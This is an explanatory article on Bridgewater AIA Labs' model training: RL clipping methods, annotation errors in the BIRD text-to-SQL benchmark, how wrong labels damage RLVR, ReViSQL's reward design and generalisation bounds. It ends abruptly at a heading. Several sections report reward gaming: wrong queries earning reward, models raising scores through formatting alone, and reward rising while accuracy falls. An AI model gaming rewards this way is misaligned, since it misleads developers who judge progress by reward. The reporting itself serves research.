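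CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), limits that ratio. Thinking Machines Lab's *CISPO* gives Tinker's default upper limit as 4, with no lower limit, which is why Bridgewater calls the clipping asymmetric. With this limit, the word that would have counted six times counts four times.

MiniMax invented CISPO for a different reason. PPO and GRPO, in their original forms, ignore a word once its ratio has moved too far in the direction that training is pushing it. MiniMax found that this dropped rare but useful words, such as "However" and "Wait", that a model uses when it starts to question its own reasoning. CISPO limits the influence of these words but never drops them, and on mathematics problems it matched DAPO, a competing method, in half the training steps. The study indicates that Bridgewater's baseline was plain importance sampling, which doesn't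 drop words either. If so, keeping these words can't explain Bridgewater's gain. Without the limit, the two methods make the same updates, so the 10.1-point gain should come from the limit.

The last change was on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model writes an answer and a "teacher" model grades every word of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the only feedback is who won. Distillation is more like having someone grade each move. The penalty for a word is

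log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

If the student gave a word a probability of 80% and the teacher would have given it 20%, the penalty is log 4, or about 1.39. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero.

The teacher is usually a stronger model. AIA Labs instead used the student's own best earlier version and combined the penalty with the reward for a correct label. Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the current version on separate validation documents and made it the new teacher only if its accuracy was the highest so far. This did 3.1 points better than keeping the original Qwen model as the teacher throughout. A fixed teacher that scored 44.8% would presumably have kept pulling the student back towards its old habits. (*DeepSeekMath* describes a similar arrangement, in which the model must stay close to a reference copy of itself that training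 replaces at intervals, but without the condition that the new copy be better.)

The three gains add up to 25.3 points, but the full recipe beat plain GRPO by only 11.2. Bridgewater measured each gain by removing or replacing one part of the full recipe, and the parts evidently depend on one another. With fully mixed batches, accuracy fell to about 72%, slightly below plain GRPO, so the other two changes did not improve accuracy without the rotation.

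### How much the comparison proves

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison was not independent and that both companies had an interest in the result. Thinking Machines Lab sells the platform, and Bridgewater tells its clients that its judgment is special. Outsiders can't check the scores without the documents and the labels.

Bridgewater also doesn't give the number of test documents. With 200 documents, a lead of 6.5 points would be only about 1.7 standard errors, which could be luck. With 1,000, it would be nearly four. Bridgewater says other internal tasks show the same pattern, which makes luck less likely, but it gives no figures for those either.

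"Correct" here means that the model's answer matched that of Bridgewater's investors, and the study doesn't report how often the investors agree with each other. The model's 84.7% would be close to the investors' own rate of agreement if two of them would give the same answer on 88% of these documents, but well below it if they would agree on 99%. Matching the investors also doesn't show that they are right, since a model that did so perfectly could still filter out an article that would have made them money.

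In three of the six tasks, the model locates boilerplate, and the right answer probably depends more on house conventions than on insight into markets. A model that learns those conventions saves time, but its success on these tasks is weak evidence that a machine can absorb an investor's judgment. Separate scores for the relevance tasks would be more informative than the average of all six.

The frontier models also had less information, since they received instructions while Qwen learned from a large set of labelled examples. *Small but mighty* (2026), a commentary on the study by the law firm CMS, mentions retrieval-augmented generation, an alternative that adds a company's own information to the prompt. For a new article, a program could look up the twenty most similar articles that the investors had already judged and add those judgments to GPT-5.5's prompt. Bridgewater doesn't report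 trying this. If it worked, it would close part of the gap without any training, though longer prompts would make the frontier model even more expensive.

The cost advantage is easier to believe, because Qwen is a much smaller model. Filtering that costs $1,000 to run with the frontier model would cost about $72 with Qwen. These figures leave out the cost of the vendors' labels, the experts' time and the training runs, so the saving is largest for a firm that filters many documents.

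### Will general models catch up?

*Do Smaller AI Models Threaten the Big Technology Companies?*, a Financial Times column by Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), describes how the legal AI company Harvey and its partner Fireworks AI tuned the Chinese model Kimi 2.6 for legal work. They had it attempt legal tasks, threw away the wrong answers and trained it on the right ones. Its performance improved by almost 40%, to the level of frontier models, at an eleventh of the cost. But days before they published the results, Anthropic released a new Opus model that set records on the same tests.

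Bridgewater replies that newer frontier models are barely improving on its tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only slightly more accurate. Bridgewater's own table is less clear. OpenAI's score rose 2.4 points in the seven weeks from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while Claude's rose 0.8 points in 16 weeks. At those rates, OpenAI would have matched the trained model by early September 2026, and Anthropic would need another two and a half years. Two models from each company are too few to choose between these estimates. The comparison also ends with Opus 4.8, and there seem to be no public scores for Anthropic's Fable 5 or anything since.

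The better argument for a lasting lead is that frontier models lack information that greater intelligence can't supply. Nothing on the internet records which articles Bridgewater's investors find interesting, so a more intelligent model would still have to guess. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think this could make tuning for one firm more durable than tuning for a whole profession, since legal knowledge is mostly public, unlike a firm's house view. General models could still narrow the gap by asking better questions or learning more from a few examples. AI companies also hire experts to write down professional knowledge for training data, which should help models learn the tastes Bridgewater's investors share with other macro investors. The tastes unique to Bridgewater's investors are harder to capture, though they may be only a small part of the whole.

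A firm can also retrain on a better base model. In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small, a model designed for customers to tune. ifeng's *Former OpenAI CTO Launches New Model* (2026) reports that the company tested the model on an investment-analysis task made from public earnings calls. The model needed 75 training steps to match the score its predecessor reached in 200, and it finished with a higher score. If that holds for Bridgewater's tasks, progress in general models makes the firm's labels more useful, because the same labels can train each new generation. Unless the investors' interests change, a clean set of expert judgments should stay useful longer than a trained model, which may be out of date within months.

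A new base model could also remove the political risk of depending on Chinese work. The State of AI argues that no comparable American open-weight model existed when AIA Labs trained Bridgewater's model. Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, about two weeks after the study. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor note that American models carry political risks too, since the US government briefly restricted exports of Fable 5.

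The supply of labels depends on the investors. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor ask whether employees will help train a model on expertise they spent decades acquiring if they suspect their employer will then replace them. The question is especially relevant at Bridgewater because AIA Labs says openly that it is building a machine to do everything its investors do.

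## A model that writes database queries, and the cost of wrong training labels

The document model did poorly until AIA Labs cleaned its training labels. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who is also affiliated with AIA Labs, has studied how much harm wrong labels do. In three related papers from 2026, he and his colleagues found that a popular benchmark for database queries is full of errors, showed that such errors undermine RLVR, and trained a model called ReViSQL on corrected data. They report that it was the first AI system to match human experts on that benchmark.

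### From a question to a query

SQL is the standard language for getting information out of databases, and text-to-SQL is the task of turning a plain question into an SQL query. Suppose a table called "inflation" has columns for country, year and rate. The question "Which countries had inflation above 5% in 2022?" becomes:

```
SELECT country
FROM inflation
WHERE year = 2022 AND rate > 5;
```

The query specifies the column to return, the table to search and the conditions a row must meet. If the table has a row for every month, the results will include a country that passed 5% only in March, and will list a country that passed it every month twelve times. The query looks safe, and the database will not report an error in either case.

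Databricks, Snowflake, Google and Amazon all offer text-to-SQL tools, as Kang points out in a blog post. The unit is probably interested in the technology because an artificial investor has to get its figures from Bridgewater's database, and a slightly wrong query would give it a plausible but wrong number.

### Errors in the BIRD benchmark

BIRD is the most widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. Each item has a question, a database, and a "gold" query written by a person, often with a note of background knowledge. A system passes an item if its query returns the same results as the gold query. If the gold query is wrong, a correct query usually fails.

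Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in Mini-Dev, an official sample of BIRD. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 inspected each item by running its own queries and flagged 274. The researchers confirmed 228 by hand, then looked for the same mistakes in other items and added errors from an earlier audit by a team called Arcwise. In a second benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, they found errors in 76 of the 121 questions with public answers. AIA Labs had no visible part in this study, which Google and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy helped fund.

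One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the gold query includes kindergarten. Another asks who drove the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and in text order 11:00 comes before 2:05, so the gold query would miss a lap of eleven minutes. The question also doesn't specify the year of the race, or whether the answer should be the driver's name or ID number.

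The count depends partly on how strict the reviewer is, since some errors are more debatable than others. Arcwise had found errors in only 32.3% of the same questions. But even that rate is high for a test on which the leading systems may be a point or two apart.

To see how much the errors matter, Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Its queries had often been right where the annotators' were wrong, for example when the annotators forgot to remove duplicates before counting. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh. SFT CodeS-15B dropped from 56% to 52%, partly because it had received credit for making the same mistakes as the annotators.

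The old ranking predicted the new one poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 means the same order. With only 16 systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. Small moves in the ranking also mean little, because with 100 questions a single answer changes a system's score by a full percentage point. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the change in ranking, because before correction these 100 questions ranked the systems much as the full development set did (a correlation of 0.85).

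### Why RLVR seemed to tolerate wrong labels

In RLVR, the label determines which attempts earn a reward. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 but the label is 15, and of eight attempts, five answer 12 and three answer 15. The average reward is 0.375. Under GRPO, each wrong attempt then has an advantage of 1.29 and each right one has an advantage of −0.77, so training favours the wrong answer.

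Yet several studies had found that wrong labels do little harm in RLVR. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained on entirely wrong answers scored within 5% of one trained on right answers when tested on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. If wrong labels do so little harm, paying experts to check them would be a waste of money.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined Shao and colleagues' data. AIA Labs sponsored the study, and Kang lists it as an affiliation alongside the university. The supposedly wrong labels were answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that had been marked wrong. Zhu and Kang read 20 of them and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to match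 the same answer written in a different form.

They then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, mathematical software compared the "wrong" label with that list, and GPT-5 judged the labels that still seemed wrong. The researchers inspected 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, improved its instructions and repeated the check on a new sample, in which they found no mistakes. The procedure removed 16.4% of the labels as correct or possibly correct, which left 12,769 problems with labels that really were wrong. (The first sample of 20 had evidently overstated the problem.)

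Zhu and Kang trained the same small model on this set with GRPO and compared it with a model trained on correct labels. The first model's accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 8.5 points lower on problems from AMC, an easier one. It also did no better than a model rewarded just for putting any answer in a box. This helps to explain the earlier results, because wrong labels can still teach a model to present its answers in the expected form, which raises its score without improving its mathematics.

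Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than it had before training. But its average reward during training was 149% higher than when it was trained on correct labels. The wrong labels were the model's own typical mistakes, so it could match them easily, and each match made it more confident in those mistakes.

Random labels did even more damage. Training on random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. Most of these labels match none of the model's attempts, so it learns nothing from them. The harm presumably comes from the few that happen to match one attempt, because GRPO reinforces a rare success very strongly.

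"Destructive" is a fair word when all the labels are wrong, but the loss was only 1.5 points when 10% of them were. How much cleaning a data set helps therefore depends on what share of its labels are wrong.

### Why better algorithms did not help

Ang Lv and colleagues had found that RLVR still works when 40% of rewards are flipped at random. Random flips are much easier to handle than wrong labels. With random flips, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, so over many attempts the training signal is weaker but still favors right answers. A wrong label rewards the same mistake every time, so more attempts reinforce it.

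Zhu and Kang tested five improved versions of GRPO on data in which half the labels were wrong. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the tests, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean labels.

One of the five, PGFC, adjusts rewards according to how often the labels are wrong. Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate, which nobody would know in practice, and it still failed. Its formula assumes that errors are random, and knowing that half the labels are wrong doesn't reveal which half. Another method, DAPO, skips problems on which all attempts earn the same reward, which is meant to focus training on the informative ones. But a wrong label that matches one of the model's common mistakes also produces mixed rewards, so DAPO keeps the problem.

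The mathematics experiments used one small model and artificial errors, so the researchers also ran experiments on larger models with real errors. They took 600 items from BIRD's training set and corrected the 372 that had errors. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original items. PGFC did not reliably help here either. The researchers tested the models on Arcwise's corrected version of Mini-Dev, so the answer key did not come from the people who corrected the training data.

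This is good evidence for tasks with one checkable answer. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they did not test open-ended tasks or training that rewards the intermediate steps of an argument. They also did not test CISPO, the method used to train Bridgewater's document model, though CISPO has no way to identify wrong labels.

### ReViSQL's corrected data

In *ReViSQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) then corrected a larger part of BIRD's training set and trained a model on it. The paper's first version, from March 2026, lists all four researchers, including Kang, only under the University of Illinois. A later version adds Kang's affiliation with AIA Labs and acknowledges the unit's sponsorship.

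The team sampled 2,500 items. An SQL expert corrected each one with hints from an AI reviewer, and a second expert worked out a correction independently before looking at the first expert's. About one in six corrections failed this check and went back for another round. In the five cases where the two experts still disagreed, a group of three voted. The experts found errors in 61.1% of the items and in 52.1% of the gold queries. After the review, 2,462 items remained.

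Many gold queries were too simple for real data. A query for the range of basketball players' body mass index included players whose weight was missing. A query for the cheapest car returned one car even if several shared the lowest price. The notes could be wrong too. One defined "at least 10 movies" as more than 10. The experts discarded a question about how many suppliers were in the United States, because the database didn't record suppliers' locations.

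AI could not have done this alone, because the AI reviewer caught only 24.5% of the errors. When it did flag an error, it was right 90.6% of the time. A similar reviewer had caught 85.7% of the errors Arcwise recorded in Mini-Dev, perhaps because those were mainly the more obvious ones.

Training on the corrected data raised single-answer accuracy by 8.2 to 13.9 points, depending on the test, even though the original training set had almost four times as many items. With the original data, the model's reward rose throughout training while its accuracy on correct questions fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the problem.

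Wrong labels also misled the researchers about when to stop training. They periodically tested the model on items held back from training and kept the version that scored highest. The version from step 30 scored highest on uncorrected items, but the version from step 290 scored highest on corrected ones and was 8.6 points more accurate than the step 30 version on a fully corrected test.

### Training without a hand-built pipeline

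Most leading text-to-SQL systems use scaffolding, a hand-built sequence of steps around a language model. One step picks the relevant columns, another drafts queries, a third repairs the ones that fail, and a fourth chooses which query to use. An early mistake can cause errors in later steps.

ReViSQL replaces most of this with training. Like the document model, the March version used Qwen3-235B, the Tinker service and CISPO. The model receives the question, the note and a description of the database. It can run trial queries and look at the results for up to five turns before answering. It earns 1 if its answer's result matches the gold query's result, 0 if it doesn't, and -1 if it never answers.

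The system reached its headline accuracy of 93.2% by writing 129 candidate queries for each question and grouping them by the result they returned. The original Qwen model, without the special training, rejected groups that seemed to ignore part of the question, and the system took its answer from the largest remaining group. A single answer from the trained model was right only about 80% of the time on the same test, so generating many candidates and choosing among them added about 13 points.

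Zhu and colleagues used two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the gold queries, while Arcwise-Plat-Full also corrects the questions and notes. The table includes ReViSQL-K2.6, which the team later built on the open-weight Chinese model Kimi-K2.6.

| System | Only queries corrected | Everything corrected | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch-SQL (best earlier open-source system) | 83.3% | 88.2% | $0.056 |
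| Small ReViSQL, 5 candidates | 83.4% | 86.2% | $0.007 |
| Large ReViSQL, 5 candidates | 88.4% | 90.3% | $0.039 |
| Large ReViSQL, 129 candidates | 93.2% | 93.8% | $0.99 |
| ReViSQL-K2.6, one answer | 91.4% | 93.8% | $0.035 |
| ReViSQL-K2.6, 16 candidates | 93.0% | – | $0.56 |

The claim that ReViSQL matches the previous best open-source system at 7.5 times lower cost is based on the small model, which has 30 billion parameters. That model matches the earlier system when only the queries are corrected, but trails it by two points when everything is corrected. The most accurate March version cost about 18 times as much per question as OpenSearch-SQL. ReViSQL-K2.6 is stronger evidence for the method, because with a single answer it is cheaper and more accurate than OpenSearch-SQL.

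The claim that the model needs no scaffolding also doesn't hold for some databases in Spider 2.0-Snow, whose full descriptions are too long for the model to read. For those, the researchers borrowed a filtering step from another system and had a second language model remove irrelevant parts of the descriptions.

### Rewarding the right query for the right reason

Clean data alone brought ReViSQL-K2.6 to 88.6% on the test with corrected queries. Much of the remaining improvement came from changing the reward. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* describes two ways that matching the gold result can mislead a model.

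A wrong query can return the right result by luck. For example, one question is how much a customer spends on an average book order. The correct query adds up the prices in each order and averages the totals. A wrong query that averages the prices of individual books returns the same number, because each of this customer's orders contains only one book. In a pilot run, 32.8% of the rewards for supposedly correct answers went to queries that were not equivalent to the gold query.

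The team therefore added VeriEQL, a program that looks for a small made-up database on which two queries would give different results. If it finds one, the reward falls from 1 to 0.8. The penalty is mild, perhaps because VeriEQL simplifies the types of data in each column and might produce a database that could never exist.

A model can also ignore the note that comes with a question. For one question, the note defines "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model used less than 5, a limit it had presumably learned in earlier training. Ignored notes caused 24.2% of failures in a pilot analysis. The new reward deducts 0.1 if the model doesn't first restate each note as a requirement, and another 0.1 if it doesn't check its final query against them. The software checks only that these passages are present, so a careless restatement would not be penalized.

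With both changes, accuracy on a single answer rose from 88.6% to 91.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 498. Thinking Machines reports that ReViSQL-K2.6 is more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, which score in the mid-80s, and costs 12% to 15% as much.

### Testing the human-level claim

The human score of 92.96% comes from BIRD's creators, who measured it on the benchmark's hidden test set. ReViSQL was tested on different questions, from Mini-Dev, with a corrected answer key. *ReViSQL* calls the human figure a "proxy", and *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that it comes from the original benchmark. There seems to be no published human score on the corrected questions. ReViSQL would be about four points behind experts who got 97% of them right, but ahead of experts who got 90%.

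The human score of 93% on the hidden test is also strangely high. In Mini-Dev, the researchers corrected 80 of the 498 gold queries even when they took each question as written. Someone who answered every question perfectly would have matched only about 84% of the original answers, or slightly more, since a wrong query sometimes returns the right result. The higher score on the hidden test suggests that it contains fewer errors than Mini-Dev, or that the people tested made the same mistakes as the annotators, in which case the score measures agreement with the annotators rather than accuracy.

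Even if the human mark of 92.96% is accurate, the margin above it is tiny. The March result of 93.17% is 464 correct answers out of 498, one more than needed to pass the human mark. ReViSQL-K2.6, with 16 candidates, got 463, the minimum needed. With only 498 questions, the scores are uncertain by about two percentage points either way. The later version of the paper more carefully describes the model as "statistically indistinguishable from the human proxy", but any score above about 91% would pass that test.

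The comparison between ReViSQL and other AI systems may also favor ReViSQL because Kang's group both corrected its training data and made the final corrections to the test. If the group has habits, such as a usual way of handling ties or duplicates, ReViSQL could learn them in training and earn credit for them on the test, while the other systems could not. This probably isn't the main reason for ReViSQL's success, because the corrected data also improved accuracy by 13.9 points on Spider 2.0-Snow, whose answers the group had not corrected.

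ReViSQL's 93.2% isn't comparable with scores on the original BIRD, because the questions differ and the original answer key penalises some correct queries. Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04% on the original, and Thinking Machines puts the top of the leaderboard at 82%. CHESS, with no change to the system, gained 19 points on its 100 questions because the researchers had corrected the errors. If the hidden test has as many wrong gold queries as Mini-Dev, a system that always wrote correct SQL might score only in the mid-80s.

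The leaderboard scores, however, can be compared with the human score because both come from the hidden test. People still score about 11 points higher than the best AI system, though some of the gap may reflect their skill at guessing what the annotators meant. Comparing ReViSQL directly with people would be fairly cheap. SQL experts who had not worked on the benchmark could answer the same 498 corrected questions, with the same notes and the same chance to try out queries first.

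## A guarantee for how well trained models generalise

When the labels in BIRD were wrong, a model's reward could rise while its accuracy fell. Even with perfect labels, a high reward can mislead, because a model may have memorised the answers to its training questions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives a generalisation bound for models trained with RLVR. This is a mathematically guaranteed limit on how far a model's accuracy on new questions of the same kind can fall below its accuracy on the training questions. AIA Labs sponsored this paper too.

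Experiments on how well RLVR generalises have given mixed results. For example, *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu et al.) found that RLVR generalised better than training a model to copy given answers, but only for certain combinations of model size and training question.

### Why a good training score can be luck

Suppose a model gets 70% of 500,000 questions right. If somebody had chosen the model before collecting the questions, its true accuracy would almost certainly be very close to 70%. But training selects a model because it does well on those particular questions, so its true accuracy may be lower. Similarly, if 1,000 people each flip a coin ten times, one of them will probably get ten heads, and picking that person out afterwards is no evidence that they have any skill.

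The allowance for luck therefore has to grow with the number of candidates. A file of C bits can describe 2^C different models. For one model fixed in advance, the chance that its score on n questions exceeds its true accuracy by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), a result called Hoeffding's inequality. Multiplying by 2^C limits the chance that any of the candidates got that lucky. Setting the product equal to δ, the acceptable risk that the guarantee is false, and solving for t gives

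gap ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) presents a bound of this kind and suggests using the size of the model's compressed file for C. A model that fits the training data and compresses well will then, with probability at least 1 − δ, do nearly as well on new data as on the training data.

### Vacuous and informative bounds

A model with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each needs a file of 64 billion bits. With 500,000 questions and a δ of 5%, the formula limits the fall in accuracy to about 21,000 percentage points. Since accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, the bound is true but useless, or "vacuous".

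If 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, are enough to describe the model, the same formula gives a gap of 7.4 points. With 95% confidence, a model that got 70% of the training questions right would get more than 62% of new ones right, so this bound is non-vacuous.

Older theories of generalisation have a similar problem with large models, because they penalise a type of model for everything it could learn. Neural networks can memorise images with random labels, so under these theories they count as likely to memorise anything. Wilson argues that generalisation depends on how simple the chosen solution is, even if the model could have found a complicated one. Lotfi, Finzi, Wilson and others (2023) used compression to get the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for language models, covering the initial stage of training, when the models learn to predict text. The AIA Labs paper extends the method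 to RLVR.

### Making the trained part small enough

The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, existed before the RLVR training began, so the file needs to describe only what the training changed. That description can still be too large, even with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method many developers already use that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The smallest ordinary add-on for a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million numbers, and at 16 bits each the formula would give a gap of almost 580 points. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) puts the budget for a gap of about 10 points at a few kilobytes, which is more than 500 times smaller than the smallest LoRA add-on for Qwen3.5-4B.

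Zhu and colleagues call their procedure for meeting this budget Progressive RLVR. They first train a teacher, a copy of Qwen3.5-4B with a large LoRA add-on, using ordinary RLVR. The teacher can be large because the formula already accounts for luck among all possible files of a given size, so it doesn't matter how the researchers found their final file.

The student is another copy of the same base model, with a much smaller add-on called TinyLoRA. A language model keeps most of its parameters in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. TinyLoRA has 16 fixed patterns of change for each of 249 matrices, and training adjusts only how strongly each pattern is applied. This means training sets 249 × 16 = 3,984 numbers. The patterns come from the base model and a fixed random seed, so they add nothing to the file.

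It is surprising that so few numbers can be enough. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, who developed TinyLoRA, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training the same 13 numbers to copy worked solutions reached only 83%. Their explanation is that a solution contains many details that don't matter, and a model trained to copy it has to store them all, whereas a reward carries only the information about what worked. They also suspect that the model already has the necessary knowledge and mainly needs to change its style. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the untrained model a score of 88% on the same problems, so part of the gain may come from learning what the test expects an answer to look like.)

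The student learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation, the word-by-word grading that AIA Labs also used for its document model. Using ordinary RLVR instead to train so few parameters lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15 points on average.

The last step is quantisation, which rounds each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five levels. At 16 bits each, the numbers would take about 64,000 bits, and the guaranteed gap in mathematics would be 27 points. With five levels, each number needs about 2.3 bits, and giving the shortest codes to the most common levels saves more. The finished files are all under a kilobyte. Using two levels ruined the students' accuracy, while using many made the files grow faster than the accuracy improved. The team compared ten settings and added four bits to each file to account for choosing among them.

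### The paper's own bound

The simple formula assumes a fixed score for each question, but a language model's answers vary from run to run. Zhu and colleagues handle this by separating the randomness from the model. They add a random number to the model's score for each possible next word and choose the word with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each word is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it.

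For example, a model might give "rise" a probability of 70% and "fall" 30%. The logarithms are −0.36 and −1.20. If the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5, the totals are −0.16 and 0.30, and the model writes "fall". The question and the random numbers now determine the answer, so the usual argument applies.

Running a model on hundreds of thousands of questions is expensive, so the team measured accuracy on a random sample of s = 4,096 training questions, with k = 64 answers to each. The guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus

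√(ln(3/δ) / 2s) + (1 + 1/√k) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2n)

The first term allows for luck in the sample, and the factor containing k allows for luck in the answers. The small term 2 ln C is needed because the length of the file isn't fixed in advance. In mathematics, the formula subtracts about 2.2 points for the sample and 8.6 for the rest, while the simple formula would have subtracted 7.7 in total.

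| Domain | Questions in the data set | File size in bits | Guaranteed gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The text-to-SQL bound is the tightest because its data set is by far the largest. The programming and general-knowledge files are small because more than 80% of their dials ended up at a level close to zero.

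### What the students achieved

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's own, although the paper doesn't use that term. In the table, the gaps between the student's accuracy and the guarantee follow from the formula and run from 6.0 to 10.9 points. In an appendix on text-to-SQL, the base model scores 4%, the student scores 64% and the guarantee is 56%, which would be a relative gain of 1,300% over the base model.

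The text-to-SQL gain probably overstates how much SQL the student learned. The model must put its final query between special markers, and an answer without them counts as wrong. A base model that gets only 4% right may be fairly good at SQL and fail mostly on the format. Zhu and colleagues don't separate improvement in SQL from improvement in formatting.

The guarantee also applies only to the student, so a company that wanted it would have to use a model less accurate than the teacher. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Distillation and rounding lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points in every domain except text-to-SQL.

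### The alternative of a plain test

The usual check for memorisation is much simpler. Developers hold back some questions, train on the rest and test the finished model on those they held back. Since the held-back questions weren't used to choose the model, the size of its file doesn't matter. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for this case too. With 4,096 fresh questions and 64 answers to each, it allows a gap of only 2.4 points.

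Plain tests usually give tighter guarantees than bounds like the AIA Labs result, which belongs to a family called *PAC-Bayes*. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) compares PAC-Bayes bounds with plain tests for 11 trained classifiers. The plain test gave the tighter guarantee for 10 of them.

Most of the data was in effect already held back. Each stage of training used 200 batches of 64 questions, or about 12,800 in total, so the mathematics student had learned from at most 6% of its data set. The team must therefore have measured "training" accuracy almost entirely on questions the student had never seen. If the bound had been based only on the number of questions used in training, the gap in mathematics would have been about 39 points rather than 10.9.

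*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) points out that examples held back for a plain test cannot be used for training. This loss matters most when examples are scarce, which is also when the AIA Labs bound is weakest. The unit had thousands of labelled documents for its triage model. With 5,000 examples, even the smallest file in the table would give a gap of about 55 points, while holding back 1,000 of them for a plain test would give a gap of about 4 points.

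The bound is more useful as an explanation. A test shows that a model does well on new questions but not why. The mathematics student's file has fewer bits than the number of questions it trained on, so its training can't have stored many of the answers. It must have learned something more general, even if that is partly style and format.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The base model adds nothing to the file's size because the proof treats the model as fixed before anyone drew the questions. But many of the questions come from public collections, and Alibaba may have trained Qwen on them. Morris and colleagues raise a similar suspicion about an earlier Qwen model, which learned school mathematics from unusually few trained numbers. Answers memorised at that stage would raise the measured accuracy without making the file larger, and the guarantee might then fail for questions Qwen hasn't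 seen. Zhu and colleagues don't list this among their limitations. A plain test on questions from the same collections would have the same weakness, so the safest check uses questions written after the base model's release.

One limitation they do list is the size of their model, which has 4 billion parameters. Companies often use models many times larger, including the ones behind Bridgewater's document model and ReViSQL. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance.

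A more basic limitation is that new questions must come from the same distribution as the training questions, meaning the same mix of topics, styles and difficulty. The 2.5 million text-to-SQL questions are synthetic and cover 16,583 databases, so the guarantee is for more synthetic questions about that collection. It doesn't cover questions that a company's staff ask about the company's own database, or agents whose live tools change after training, such as one that searches the day's news.

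The team also tested its student models outside the domains they were trained on. In 9 of the 12 combinations of training and test domain, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's accuracy. Training on mathematics helped most, with a guarantee for general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy, while training on SQL left the guarantee for mathematics 4 points below it. But each guarantee required a large set of questions with known answers from the new domain, so it was effectively an ordinary test in that domain.

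An investor can't run such a test on next year's markets. Bridgewater AIA Labs writes that statistical learning works well where "exchangeability" roughly holds, meaning that the order of the examples doesn't matter, and that markets break this assumption because regimes shift. The bound requires an even stronger assumption, that every question is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. A model trained on ten years of near-zero interest rates could have a strong guarantee that no longer applies once rates rise. The assumption is safer for routine work such as finding the boilerplate in research reports, where next month's documents will mostly look like this month's.

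## PAT, the automated research analyst

AIA Labs built the Pocket Analyst Tool, or PAT, to do all the small jobs usually involved in answering an investor's question, such as finding documents, querying databases and drawing charts. The investor types a question, and PAT finds the data, writes and runs the code for an analysis, and returns an interactive report. Bridgewater hasn't said whether PAT uses the lab's document model or ReViSQL.

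Three of PAT's builders described it in May 2026 at a conference run by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Brendan McManus leads the applied AI team, Michael Ran is the project's lead investor and Santi Weight is its technical lead. Bridgewater (2026), which hosts the recording of the talk, says PAT lets investors complete hours of exploratory research in minutes. ZenML, another AI software company, reports in its summary of the talk, *Building PAT* (2026), that hundreds of investors were already using it every day. All the performance figures come from Bridgewater's own tests.

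McManus described research as a cycle in which investors notice events, ask questions about them, investigate, combine the findings and add what they learn to the firm's written knowledge. The unit wants an agent for each stage, and PAT is the one that investigates. It is meant to let investors look into questions they never had time for. In a translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Bridgewater's "AI Reform"*, McManus says that PAT has no direct part in how Bridgewater trades.

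### A question about oil

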